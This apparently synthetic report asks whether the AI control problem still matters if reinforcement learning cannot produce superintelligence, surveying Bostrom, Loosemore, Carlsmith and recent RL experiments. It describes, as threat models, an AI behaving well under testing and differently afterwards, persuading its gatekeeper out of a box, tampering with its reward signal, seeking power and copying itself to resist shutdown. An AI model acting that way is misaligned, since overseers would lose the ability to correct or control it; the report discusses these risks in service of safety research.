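# Whether the Control Problem Deserves Attention Even If Reinforcement Learning Will Not Produce Superintelligence

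## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by giving it a numerical score for the result of each thing it tries, and the system changes its behaviour so that its scores rise over time. The control problem is how the builders of a superintelligence could make sure that it does not act against their interests. A superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, is roughly an intellect far above the human level at nearly everything. The two topics became linked early because many standard illustrations of the control problem feature a machine that single-mindedly maximises some quantity, and textbooks describe RL systems in much the same words.

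Some critics think the fear depends on that resemblance. They argue that no RL system will ever become superintelligent, so stories about runaway reward-seekers describe machines that no one will build. A 2016 essay by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore provoked the dispute in this form, and defenders replied that the control problem is general and arises however people build the machine. The question is therefore whether the control problem still deserves attention if RL will not produce superintelligence. Someone can consider this without deciding whether RL will produce it.

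### What "deserves attention" can mean

The phrase "deserves attention" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the problem is real, meaning that a superintelligence could act against its builders' interests and nothing guarantees in advance that it won't. A stronger claim is that people should work on the problem now. The strongest is that effort spent on it does more good than the same effort spent on, say, pandemics or the harms of AI systems already in use.

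People switch between these senses, sometimes within one book. In *Superintelligence*, which gave the subject much of its vocabulary, Bostrom (2014) concludes from surveys of AI researchers only that the topic is "worth a closer look". Later he calls one part of the control problem worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematical talent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his *Review of SuperIntelligence*, takes Bostrom to be making the problem a top priority for mankind, and objects in particular to the idea that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement in a machine. That objection mainly weakens the case for ranking the problem so high, since a reader could accept it in full and still think that the problem exists.

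The usual argument about timing comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he asks whether it would be too soon to worry if astronomers detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. When to start depends on how long the remedy takes, not just on the date of impact. This point about timing is right, but the astronomers know what is coming, while researchers who suppose that RL is a dead end may have no idea what they are preparing for.

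In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a partial answer. He recommends starting with existing techniques because people understand them, can experiment on them, and will need the results most if the problem arrives surprisingly soon. He adds that RL could remain a component of later systems even if another technique dominates. If later systems don't use RL at all, though, the case for his advice is much weaker, and a problem could be real without there being much useful work to do on it yet.

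### Superintelligence and the control problem

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms human minds "in virtually all domains of interest", so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. He deliberately leaves open how the intellect works. Besides artificial intelligence, he considers detailed software copies of human brains, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and networks of people and machines. The definition does not mention reinforcement learning, but this does not settle the question in the defenders' favour, because the danger could still depend on the training method.

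He introduces the control problem through an old topic in economics, the principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act for it, but the agent may have different aims. A sponsor who hires programmers to build an AI faces the ordinary version, and background checks and audits help. In the control problem, the project is the principal and the superintelligence is the agent, and the project has to ensure that the system it is building will not harm the project's interests.

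Two things about this definition are easy to miss. It concerns the builders' interests, so a superintelligence that served a vicious builder perfectly would count as a solved control problem and a disaster for everyone else. It also does not strictly require obedience. Russell asks for more when he defines the problem as keeping systems of arbitrarily high intelligence strictly under human control. A machine that reliably looked after its builders while ignoring their orders would pass Bostrom's test and fail Russell's. The wording here follows Bostrom. ("AI control" now also names a narrower research programme, on getting useful work safely out of models that may be untrustworthy, and that is a separate subject.)

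Bostrom sorts the possible answers into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its builders might box it, cutting it off from networks and from any machinery it could operate. They might also arrange its surroundings to give it reasons to cooperate, stunt it by limiting its hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes what the system aims at. The builders might specify rules or goals directly, or confine the system to modest aims, which Bostrom calls domesticity. More ambitiously, they could give it a procedure for working out what to value, or start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it smarter.

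He regards capability control as a stopgap. A boxed system is useless unless somebody reads its output, and a superintelligence might win that person over. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, go further and argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. A perfect harm-checker would be a program that could tell, for any other program and input, whether running it would hurt people. But any program can be built into a new one that runs the original to the end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if the original finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can do that, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

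The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works on every system. Builders might still be able to design one particular system so that they can check it. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a machine general enough to help with epidemics or poverty would not fit within the restrictions that make checking possible. That may be true, but the proof does not establish it.

Bostrom also argues that some control method has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because a good enough planner could behave well while its builders were testing it and do something else afterwards. The ordinary engineering approach of trying a product out on a small scale and fixing what breaks would then give false comfort.

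### Reinforcement learning, with an example

In the *Introduction* to their RL textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) mention a mobile robot that collects rubbish and must decide whether to search another room or return to its charger. In a version with invented numbers, the robot's battery is low. If it searches, it finds a can (reward +1), but then the battery dies and someone has to rescue it (reward −3), which ends the run. If it recharges, it gets no reward at first, then finds a can on each of the next two steps.

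The usual objective is the expected discounted reward:

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E means an average over whatever is left to chance, which is nothing in this example. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, searching is worth 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 and recharging is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so recharging is the better choice. With γ at 0.1, the values are 0.7 and 0.11, so the robot does better by collecting the can and running out of power in the corridor. The better choice changes when γ is about 0.24. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the system becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches one.

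The robot isn't given this arithmetic. It tries both options, and training makes the choice that led to more reward more likely next time. Recharging earns no reward in itself, so the robot learns to do it only because it leads to cans. Bostrom says more generally that, insofar as such a system has a final goal, that goal stays fixed at maximising future reward, while the system learns which situations are useful for achieving it.

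RL researchers call any learner of this kind an agent, even the controller that adjusts the settings of an oil refinery. The argument about control needs a stricter definition, so an agent here means a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on the world. RL does not always produce an agent in this sense, because its product can be as simple as a lookup table from situations to actions, and a table does not choose anything for its effects. One disagreement between the two sides is whether training without RL can produce agents in the stricter sense.

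### Imitation, fine-tuning and search

Imitation learning trains a system to predict or reproduce recorded behaviour, usually human. For the robot, engineers would record a person steering it for a month and train it to make the same moves. It would then head for the charger when its battery was low because the person did, and the training would involve no reward. The most important case is the pretraining of language models, where the recorded behaviour is an enormous quantity of text and the system learns to predict each next fragment from what came before. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, hand-picked set of examples, such as good answers people have written to typical requests.

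Both are close to what *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) calls supervised learning, in which a model learns to respond to patterns in labelled data. (Some researchers classify pretraining as unsupervised learning instead, because the correct answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it.) Sutton and Barto argue that learning from examples is limited because, in unfamiliar territory, it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative, so the system has to learn from its own experience. If they are right, there is some reason to doubt that imitation alone can take a system far beyond its teachers. But they make this argument to explain why reinforcement learning, their own subject, is worth studying, and they offer no proof.

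Search over candidate outputs is different because it need not change the system. The robot's computer could draw up a hundred routes, estimate the number of cans on each and follow the best one. A language model can write fifty answers to a question, and a scoring program can keep the best. Search uses a score, as RL does, but the system doesn't learn from it. A system can therefore maximise a score without RL, which matters for the conditional. Bostrom warns that a powerful search can find something that meets the formal criterion but violates what everybody intended. His warning applies to search in general, though his main example is evolution-like methods.

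### How much "RL" covers

In the narrow sense, RL is learning by trial and error from reward, which is often delayed. This includes the robot but not pretraining. In this sense, the critics' supposition is a substantial prediction about technology, and it may well be true.

Sutton and Barto also use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL) more broadly. They separate the problem, which is to collect as much reward as possible in an uncertain world, from the methods for solving it, and count any method well suited to the problem as an RL method. This definition includes evolutionary search, in which programmers test a population of fixed behaviours and derive new ones from the best, even though no individual in the population learns anything.

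The supposition looks odd on this reading, because a superintelligence would be better than people at virtually everything, presumably including collecting reward. Christiano develops this point in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, where "episodic" means that the task comes in separate rounds, each with its own reward. He argues that any algorithm that performs well in the real world across a range of environments could also perform well on such tasks, so anyone who can build powerful AI of any kind can probably build an effective reinforcement learner. He calls episodic RL "almost a non-assumption". His argument gives a reason to think that a powerful system could be used to pursue rewards, but it doesn't show that its makers would train it that way.

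Christiano elsewhere uses the term most broadly, and acknowledges that he is stretching it. He applies "reinforcement" learning to any system that optimises an objective defined by external feedback, including supervised learning. That would roughly cover pretraining too. If RL in this sense will not produce superintelligence, then almost nothing in present-day machine learning will, and the question becomes one about preparing for an unknown technology.

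A critic and a defender can agree on every fact and still contradict each other if one uses "RL" to mean trial and error on reward and the other uses it to mean optimisation against feedback. Only the first, narrower sense gives the critics a claim worth arguing about, so the rest of this report uses "RL" in that sense unless it says otherwise.

### How developers train current models

Developers combine several methods to build the leading language models of 2026. They begin with pretraining on very large collections of text and other data, which gives the model most of its general knowledge. They usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, so that the model answers requests instead of just continuing a document. They then use RL in the narrow sense. The model attempts mathematics problems, programming tasks or longer jobs with software tools, and an automatic test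 or a second model trained to predict people's ratings scores the attempts. Training then makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. When the model is in use, developers may add search by having it produce several attempts and keeping the best.

When training mixes methods like this, "RL will not produce superintelligence" could mean that RL alone will not produce it, or that superintelligence will arrive with no RL stage at all. Hardly anyone needs to dispute the first claim, which still allows for a superintelligence whose last stage of training was RL. The second concedes more to the critics, so it is the harder test of whether the control problem still deserves attention.

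## Why some think reinforcement learning will not produce superintelligence

People who doubt that RL will produce superintelligence have different reasons. Loosemore thinks a reward signal cannot run a whole mind. Some experimenters think RL only brings out abilities that a language model already has. Others think it yields too little learning for its cost, and still others expect the decisive advance to come from a different method. Somebody could hold all four of these views and still expect another method to produce superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect any method to do so in the foreseeable future. Of the five views, only theirs would mean that there is no superintelligence to control.

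### Reward cannot run a whole mind

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore accepts that RL works in small circuits, where the reward is clear and the possible courses of action are short and few. He objects to RL at what he calls the global-control level, where one reward signal would govern everything the system does. There, he says, reward signals are almost impossible to find, and a single course of action can take years.

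Loosemore first draws on psychology. The behaviourists of the 1930s put a rat in a cage with a lever that released food, and explained its behaviour by a connection between lever and food that grew stronger with each pellet, without any planning by the rat. Loosemore says that psychologists had given up on the theory by the 1960s, largely because the rewards of most human behaviour arrive long afterwards. For example, a graduate who lands a good job did not try going to college many times before and notice that it led to one. Nor does a student in a library use L'Hôpital's rule, rather than sing on the table, because solving that exact equation once felt nice.

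The behaviourists revised the theory by giving the learner extra abilities, such as keeping records of what it had done and scanning them later. Loosemore argues that this "extra machinery" came to account for all of the learner's behaviour, until reinforcement was one number among thousands and hardly worth mentioning. He expects the same in AI. Engineers can add modelling and planning to an RL system until it becomes clever, but by then the reward no longer explains anything important about it.

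He also argues that the computing power RL needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He says a hobbyist's circuit board can balance a stick, while Go or Atari games take tens of thousands of Google's processor cores. An artificial rat would need more than all the computing power on Earth, and matching Winnie the Pooh would require turning every molecule in the universe into a computer. The examples are jokes, but he means the exponential claim seriously, and he gives no measurements for it. One commenter replied that RL is a simple loop in which the system predicts which action will bring the most reward and then takes it. On this view, any exponential growth in computing power would come from the prediction method, which engineers can replace.

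Recent work has undermined the ladder. Developers now routinely use RL to train language models on mathematics problems, which is close to the library scene that Loosemore found absurd, and they don't need a planet's worth of hardware to do it. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL and 200 practice questions to train a fairly small language model to look up facts over several steps, which no insect can do.

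Loosemore's point that reinforcement learning needs extra machinery has held up much better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so RL from scratch would hardly ever find an answer that earns a reward. RL works on language models because pretraining has already made them produce sensible attempts. Pretraining is therefore the extra machinery, and it may well account for most of the resulting model's ability. But Loosemore was wrong to conclude that the reward then stops mattering. In one of the paper's experiments, RL raised a model's success rate on the problems it trained on from about 10% to over 42%.

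If he is right about everything else, the first superintelligence will run mainly on methods other than RL, but it will still be superintelligent. He concedes at the start of the essay that future AIs might behave in ways people don't expect. He mainly objects to particular horror stories and the donations they attract.

Loosemore thinks the standard scenarios of dangerous AI have easy fixes. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that machines with almost any goal would try to gain power and resources. Loosemore would add a top-level goal that limits how far the pursuit of power and resources can override everything else. He says defenders of the scenarios always answer that the AI developed through reinforcement learning (RL), so no programmer was there to write the top-level goal. He concludes that RL is the hidden assumption behind every scenario.

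The evidence for this is thin. Loosemore relies on his own conversations and names two of the people involved, Omohundro and the researcher Daniel Dewey. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, on an RL system that might tamper with its own reward sensor. A sceptical commenter checked Karnofsky's post, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a safety group) and every index entry for RL in Bostrom's book. He found RL only as a possible part of a future system. Loosemore replied that the commenter would find the assumption in any scenario he picked.

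Even if the conversations went as Loosemore remembers, the defenders' answer required only a system whose aims nobody had written down, and a network pretrained on text is such a system even without RL. The fix is not obviously easy for hand-written goals either. Another commenter asked how a programmer would tell a chess program to limit its power, and whether using the queen would count as too much power.

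### RL brings out what was already there

The best-known experimental argument against RL concerns RL with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Researchers generally agree that this training makes models more likely to answer correctly on the first try. Yue and colleagues asked whether it also lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

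They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If its chance per try is one in ten thousand, it has only about a 2.5% chance. Allowing many tries (a large k) therefore separates problems a model rarely solves from those it practically never solves. If RL adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the starting model however many tries both get, but if RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up as k grows.

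Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using several model families of up to 32 billion parameters. The starting models caught up and then moved ahead, usually somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. In one run they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it along the way, both on those problems and on 821 it had not seen. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

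| RL steps | Practice problems, 1 try | Practice problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's first-try success rose throughout RL training, but the range of problems it could solve shrank a little. After step 150, most of the first-try gain was on problems it had practised. In a similar pair of models tested on a 30-problem competition paper, the starting model solved 23 problems at least once, while the RL version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

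A model given hundreds of tries might reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in an easier test set. The starting model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model did so for 23.

They also tested distillation, a form of imitation in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike RL, distillation expanded the range of problems the small model could solve. This is limited evidence for imitation over RL, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through large-scale RL. The researchers limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change it.

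Since then, other researchers have disputed both the result and its explanation. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that two curves can cross by chance. He retested nine public RL models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one passed his test for a real crossover. It passed narrowly, and failed once he corrected for the number of tests.

The limits on answer length were part of the problem. With a short limit, one starting model failed to finish 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its RL version, and unfinished answers count as wrong. When Yang allowed much longer answers on 1,060 competition problems, two small RL models still fell behind their starting models at somewhere between 11 and 63 tries. Two larger RL models showed no statistically significant loss.

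Yang's explanation of the real crossovers is also less pessimistic than the usual one. RL made most hard problems easier, and the loss came from the 2–3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. For example, the starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After RL, the trained model solved one in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. Still, in Yang's own training runs with a small model, every RL version fell behind the starting model at about 200 tries and was still behind at 4,096.

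Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL lets models solve essentially no new problems, because a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is about one problem in thirty, which is weak support for such a sweeping claim. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory of the trade-off in which RL reweights the strategies that the starting model already has. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage in problems that the starting model solves only occasionally.

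In contrast to these results, *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After RL it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 tries, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. It also did better with eight tries than the starting model did with 256. Among the recent results, this is the clearest case of RL expanding the range of problems a model can solve, although the starting model had already been fine-tuned for the task, so the comparison is not with the original pretrained model. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, had reported that longer RL training can expand this range, most of all where the starting model is weak. But the ProRL model is one of the two small models that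 fell behind in Yang's retest on competition mathematics.

Zhai and colleagues found mixed results in an experiment with search questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 tries, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions and the RL version solved 81, gaining five and losing one, a difference that could easily be luck. There is stronger evidence that RL did better than imitation. A model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations for the same 200 practice questions solved only 73. The RL version solved nine questions that this model missed, and the reverse happened once. On pure mathematics, which was not in the training, RL did not change the total solved.

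Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RL has trouble with the hardest problems. A common algorithm has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, each failure gets about −0.4, and training shifts the model towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail about 92% of the time.

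Cai and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning the model in each round on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 hard problems, then running RL. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. The new ideas came from the teacher, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

The claim that RL only draws out existing ability is therefore a fair description of many short training runs on mathematics, but it is too strong as a general law. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

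If the strong version is true, though, a superintelligence's abilities would have to come from pretraining, distillation or something else, and RL would make them dependable. Dependability matters a great deal in real use, where a system doesn't get 256 tries at a task and a checker to pick the best. A system that gets each step of a 20-step plan right half the time will complete the plan about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will complete the plan more than a third of the time. Even if RL did only that much, people would still have to worry about what the pretrained model could do.

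### Too little learning for the money

The difficulty with failed attempts also underlies an argument about how much computation RL needs, which the philosopher Toby Ord made in two 2025 essays, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* and *How Well Does RL Scale?* In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every fragment of text, whereas in RL on a long task it may write thousands of fragments before it gets a single pass or fail.

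A pass-or-fail grade gives a model at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, that is about eight millionths of a bit per token. The information per token falls as tasks get longer, and most of the work people would want from a superintelligence is long. Ord also argues that much of the apparent benefit of RL comes from models writing out longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

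In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly complained that RL makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including wrong turns that the model later corrected. The formula above has this property because it applies one advantage to the entire answer. A person who had solved a hard problem would instead go back over the work and decide which steps had helped.

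The weakness in the argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the corrections in pretraining concern trivial matters, such as whether a comma comes next. A reward records whether something worked, and no existing text contains that information for a problem nobody has solved. The search experiment by Zhai and colleagues is a small example. The demonstrations contained far more information per question than a pass or fail did, but the model that learned from them did worse than the one that learned from passes and fails.

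Developers can also look for richer rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use scores from other models, lists of criteria and observable changes in the environment. It says that these scores are easier to exploit than a mathematical answer key, that human checking becomes more expensive as tasks grow longer, and that reliable rewards for open-ended work remain hard to get. Ord and Karpathy have identified a real limitation, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show how far developers can overcome it.

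Neither Karpathy nor Ord concludes that advanced AI is impossible. Karpathy put human-level AI about a decade away, and Ord's essays are about the pace and cost of progress. If RL is too expensive, developers have a reason to spend their money on other methods. A superintelligence that needed a huge amount of computing for each piece of reasoning might be a little easier to supervise, since its builders could only afford to run fewer copies, but they would still have to control those copies.

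### The advance will come from another method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long thought RL should play only a minor role in AI. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a machine that learns to predict how the world changes, mainly by observing it. To act, the machine searches for the actions whose predicted results best meet its objectives, some of which its designers build in. He prefers this to RL because learning by trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous. He also thinks language models are the wrong basis for human-level intelligence.

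Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, is less specific. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models generalise much worse than people do and that progress again depends on new research ideas, not just on scaling up. He doesn't rule out RL as part of the eventual solution.

Neither position removes the control problem. LeCun's machine is an agent in the strict sense, which some products of RL are not. Minimising a cost is mathematically the same as maximising a reward with the sign reversed, and the designers still have to get the cost right. LeCun believes that built-in costs can keep such a machine safe. That would be a solution to the control problem, but someone would have to show that it works. Sutskever named his company after the goal of safe superintelligence while saying that the recipe for it was still missing.

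David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, disagree. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, not from human data. Rewards would come from things we can already measure, including profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate. A separate neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction would help correct it over time.

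In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, a safety researcher agrees that RL is the route to superintelligence but denies that their plan would control the result. An agent with the fitness reward could earn a high reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Like Bostrom, the researcher expects that testing such an agent and correcting its faults will stop working once it can plan well enough to hide what it is doing. He had earlier raised a similar objection to LeCun's paper, though LeCun's design gives RL a much smaller role.

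The evidence from 2026 is not enough to choose between these routes. The search experiment and *AuXSpec* modestly support learning from experience. The survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues, subtitled *A Path toward Superintelligence*, sorts training systems into five levels by how much they still depend on people. At the top level, the model, its tasks and its rewards all improve together without continued human design. But the survey treats that level as an idealisation and lists ways it could go wrong, such as a model and its evaluator adapting to each other while independent tests show no progress.

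LeCun's and Sutskever's alternatives have no comparable record at scale, which is normal for methods that people are still inventing. If Silver and Sutton are right, RL will produce superintelligence, and the control problem will take the form that its early defenders described.

### No method will produce it

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is heading toward superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They treat inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. They expect adoption to be slow because hospitals, courts and companies take a long time to change how they work, and safety rules slow them further where mistakes could do serious harm.

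They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could rise far above us. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters for safety. Humans have a lot of power because of their tools, and they see AI as another tool that will add to it. In some activities, they expect that AI could do little better than the best people. For example, a forecaster of world events soon reaches a limit because the events themselves are uncertain.

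If this is right about every method, the control problem as Bostrom defines it would not arise. Plenty of safety work would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, but these are ways to manage machines that people can more or less keep up with.

The argument from slow adoption is the weaker part of their case against superintelligence. A hospital may take fifteen years to change its procedures, but an AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they work. A superintelligence would also meet Bostrom's definition before anyone outside the company had adopted it. The AI Futures Project added in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had taken up chatbots at work much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest.

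The argument about ceilings is harder to answer, because some tasks probably do have them and no experiment has shown how many. But a limit on forecasting elections doesn't imply a limit on writing software or designing experiments. A machine could be far better than people at most things that matter and no better at a few.

Recent capability results fit either view. RL has produced its clearest gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that most real-world tasks can't be checked this way, and Yang, Fu and colleagues agree in their survey that open-ended tasks remain difficult. Their opponents can reply that people also use mathematics and programming to build better AI. Superhuman performance in a few checkable subjects would not amount to superintelligence, but the current difficulty of other tasks does not show that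 they will stay difficult.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a forecast, not a proof of impossibility, so how much it weakens the case for working on control depends on how confident one is in it. Someone who thought the forecast 90% likely to hold for the next few decades would have good reason to put most safety money into preventing ordinary accidents and misuse, but would still face a one-in-ten chance of a machine that nobody had worked out how to control.

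## The case that the control problem does not depend on the training method

Some of those who answered Loosemore in the comments on *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* defended reinforcement learning, but others were willing to give it up. One commenter asked him to suppose that RL doesn't scale and that future AIs will work in a way nobody can yet imagine. The control problem would remain, the commenter wrote, because people would still have to make the new system do what they want, and most goals would still lead it to seek more power.

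Another commenter suggested that the argument for AI risk applies to any AI design, and that Loosemore had mistaken RL agents, which only illustrate the argument, for its basis. The commenter recalled that five years earlier the usual example had been a utility maximiser, a machine that gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and acts to bring about the outcome with the highest. If that is right, people have illustrated the same argument with whichever kind of AI was in fashion.

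The thread also contains an argument that the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. It considers a program that takes in information and acts on the world in a loop. Such a program might be inactive (it never starts anything), reactive (it has a fixed set of reflexes), or active (it has preferences and tries to satisfy them by changing the world). An active program can end up satisfying its preferences only nominally. For example, a utility maximiser could replace its stored utility with a bigger number. A program run by a committee of voting sub-programs uses no reward, but it could fail in much the same way by repeatedly creating new members that strongly favour creating new members.

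This shows that very different designs can fail, but not that they are likely to. Loosemore agreed that people should look for designs that avoid such traps, but he denied that any system more subtle than crude RL would do something as bizarre as tampering with its own reward signal. He wrote that a teenager who doesn't want to take out the trash could redefine "trash" as whatever is in the bedroom wastebasket, but that anyone smart enough to be worth discussing eventually learns that this ends badly. He thought it almost trivial to build similar checks and balances into a well-designed AI. He may be right, but these would be a solution to the control problem for a machine that doesn't run on RL. That would make the problem easy, without showing that it only concerns reinforcement learners.

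### The argument in premises

The commenters mostly asserted that the problem is general. To argue for it, a defender needs something like these four premises:

1. A superintelligence could get its way even if people opposed it.
2. Its capability does not fix its aims (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most of the aims it could have would give it reason to keep power and stay in operation (instrumental convergence).
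4. Nobody can yet reliably give it the aims its builders intend.

If all four premises are true, builders can't count on a superintelligence to respect their interests. None of the premises mentions RL, but one of them might still be true only of systems trained by RL, so this isn't enough to show that the control problem is independent of the training method.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a longer version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He starts from the claim that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and would model the world accurately enough to include what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith then argues that people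 will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive anyway. He also argues that some of the systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, until humanity has permanently lost control, and that this would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith avoids relying on a utility maximiser, and his three properties describe what a system does, whatever training produced it. His systems need not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because they only have to beat people at some important tasks. He put the chance of every step in his argument coming true by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Someone can therefore think the argument does not depend on RL and still consider a catastrophe unlikely.

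### Could it get its way?

A superintelligence could, almost by definition, win a contest with people, since it would be better than them at strategy and persuasion. Being a machine would give it further advantages. Turner mentions in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that an AI could read thousands of books in seconds and run copies of itself on thousands of computers, so switching off any one computer would achieve little.

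People often make this point by noting that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are cleverer but not stronger. Carlsmith calls this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Much of human power comes from culture and technology, and a single person without either would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control many parts of the process that creates an AI. The comparison makes it reasonable to worry about the power of a superintelligence, but it can't show how a conflict with one would end.

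None of this requires RL, but it does require the superintelligence to be an agent, because people cannot obstruct a machine that is not trying to achieve anything. A system that only answered questions could have superhuman knowledge of strategy and never use it for its own ends, although the people who read its answers might use it for theirs.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect agents anyway. Many tasks need a system that can plan, the easiest way to build a capable system may produce one that plans, and planning might appear as a by-product of general ability. These expectations are reasonable, but how soon any of them comes true could depend heavily on the training method. The premise therefore assumes something about agency, and critics can fairly ask whether a given method produces agents.

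### Would it want what people want?

Defenders of the control problem argue that a machine can understand an aim without having it, in the way that a con artist can understand exactly what a victim wants. They therefore accept many people's first reaction to the problem, which is that a superintelligent machine would understand what its builders meant, but still think the problem remains.

Turner illustrates this with a story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about a machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. To improve its chances, it turns the whole planet into computer hardware. The machine may correctly predict that people would hate this, but the prediction doesn't affect its choice because the objective it uses to compare plans doesn't include people's feelings.

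Two commenters on Loosemore's essay argued about a related point. One wrote that a machine with an explicit definition of happiness as its goal would keep that definition however competent it became. The other replied that competence requires accurate beliefs, so we should expect a superintelligence to be accurate about its values too. This commenter added that anyone who thinks it would be right about everything except the meaning of "happiness" should explain why.

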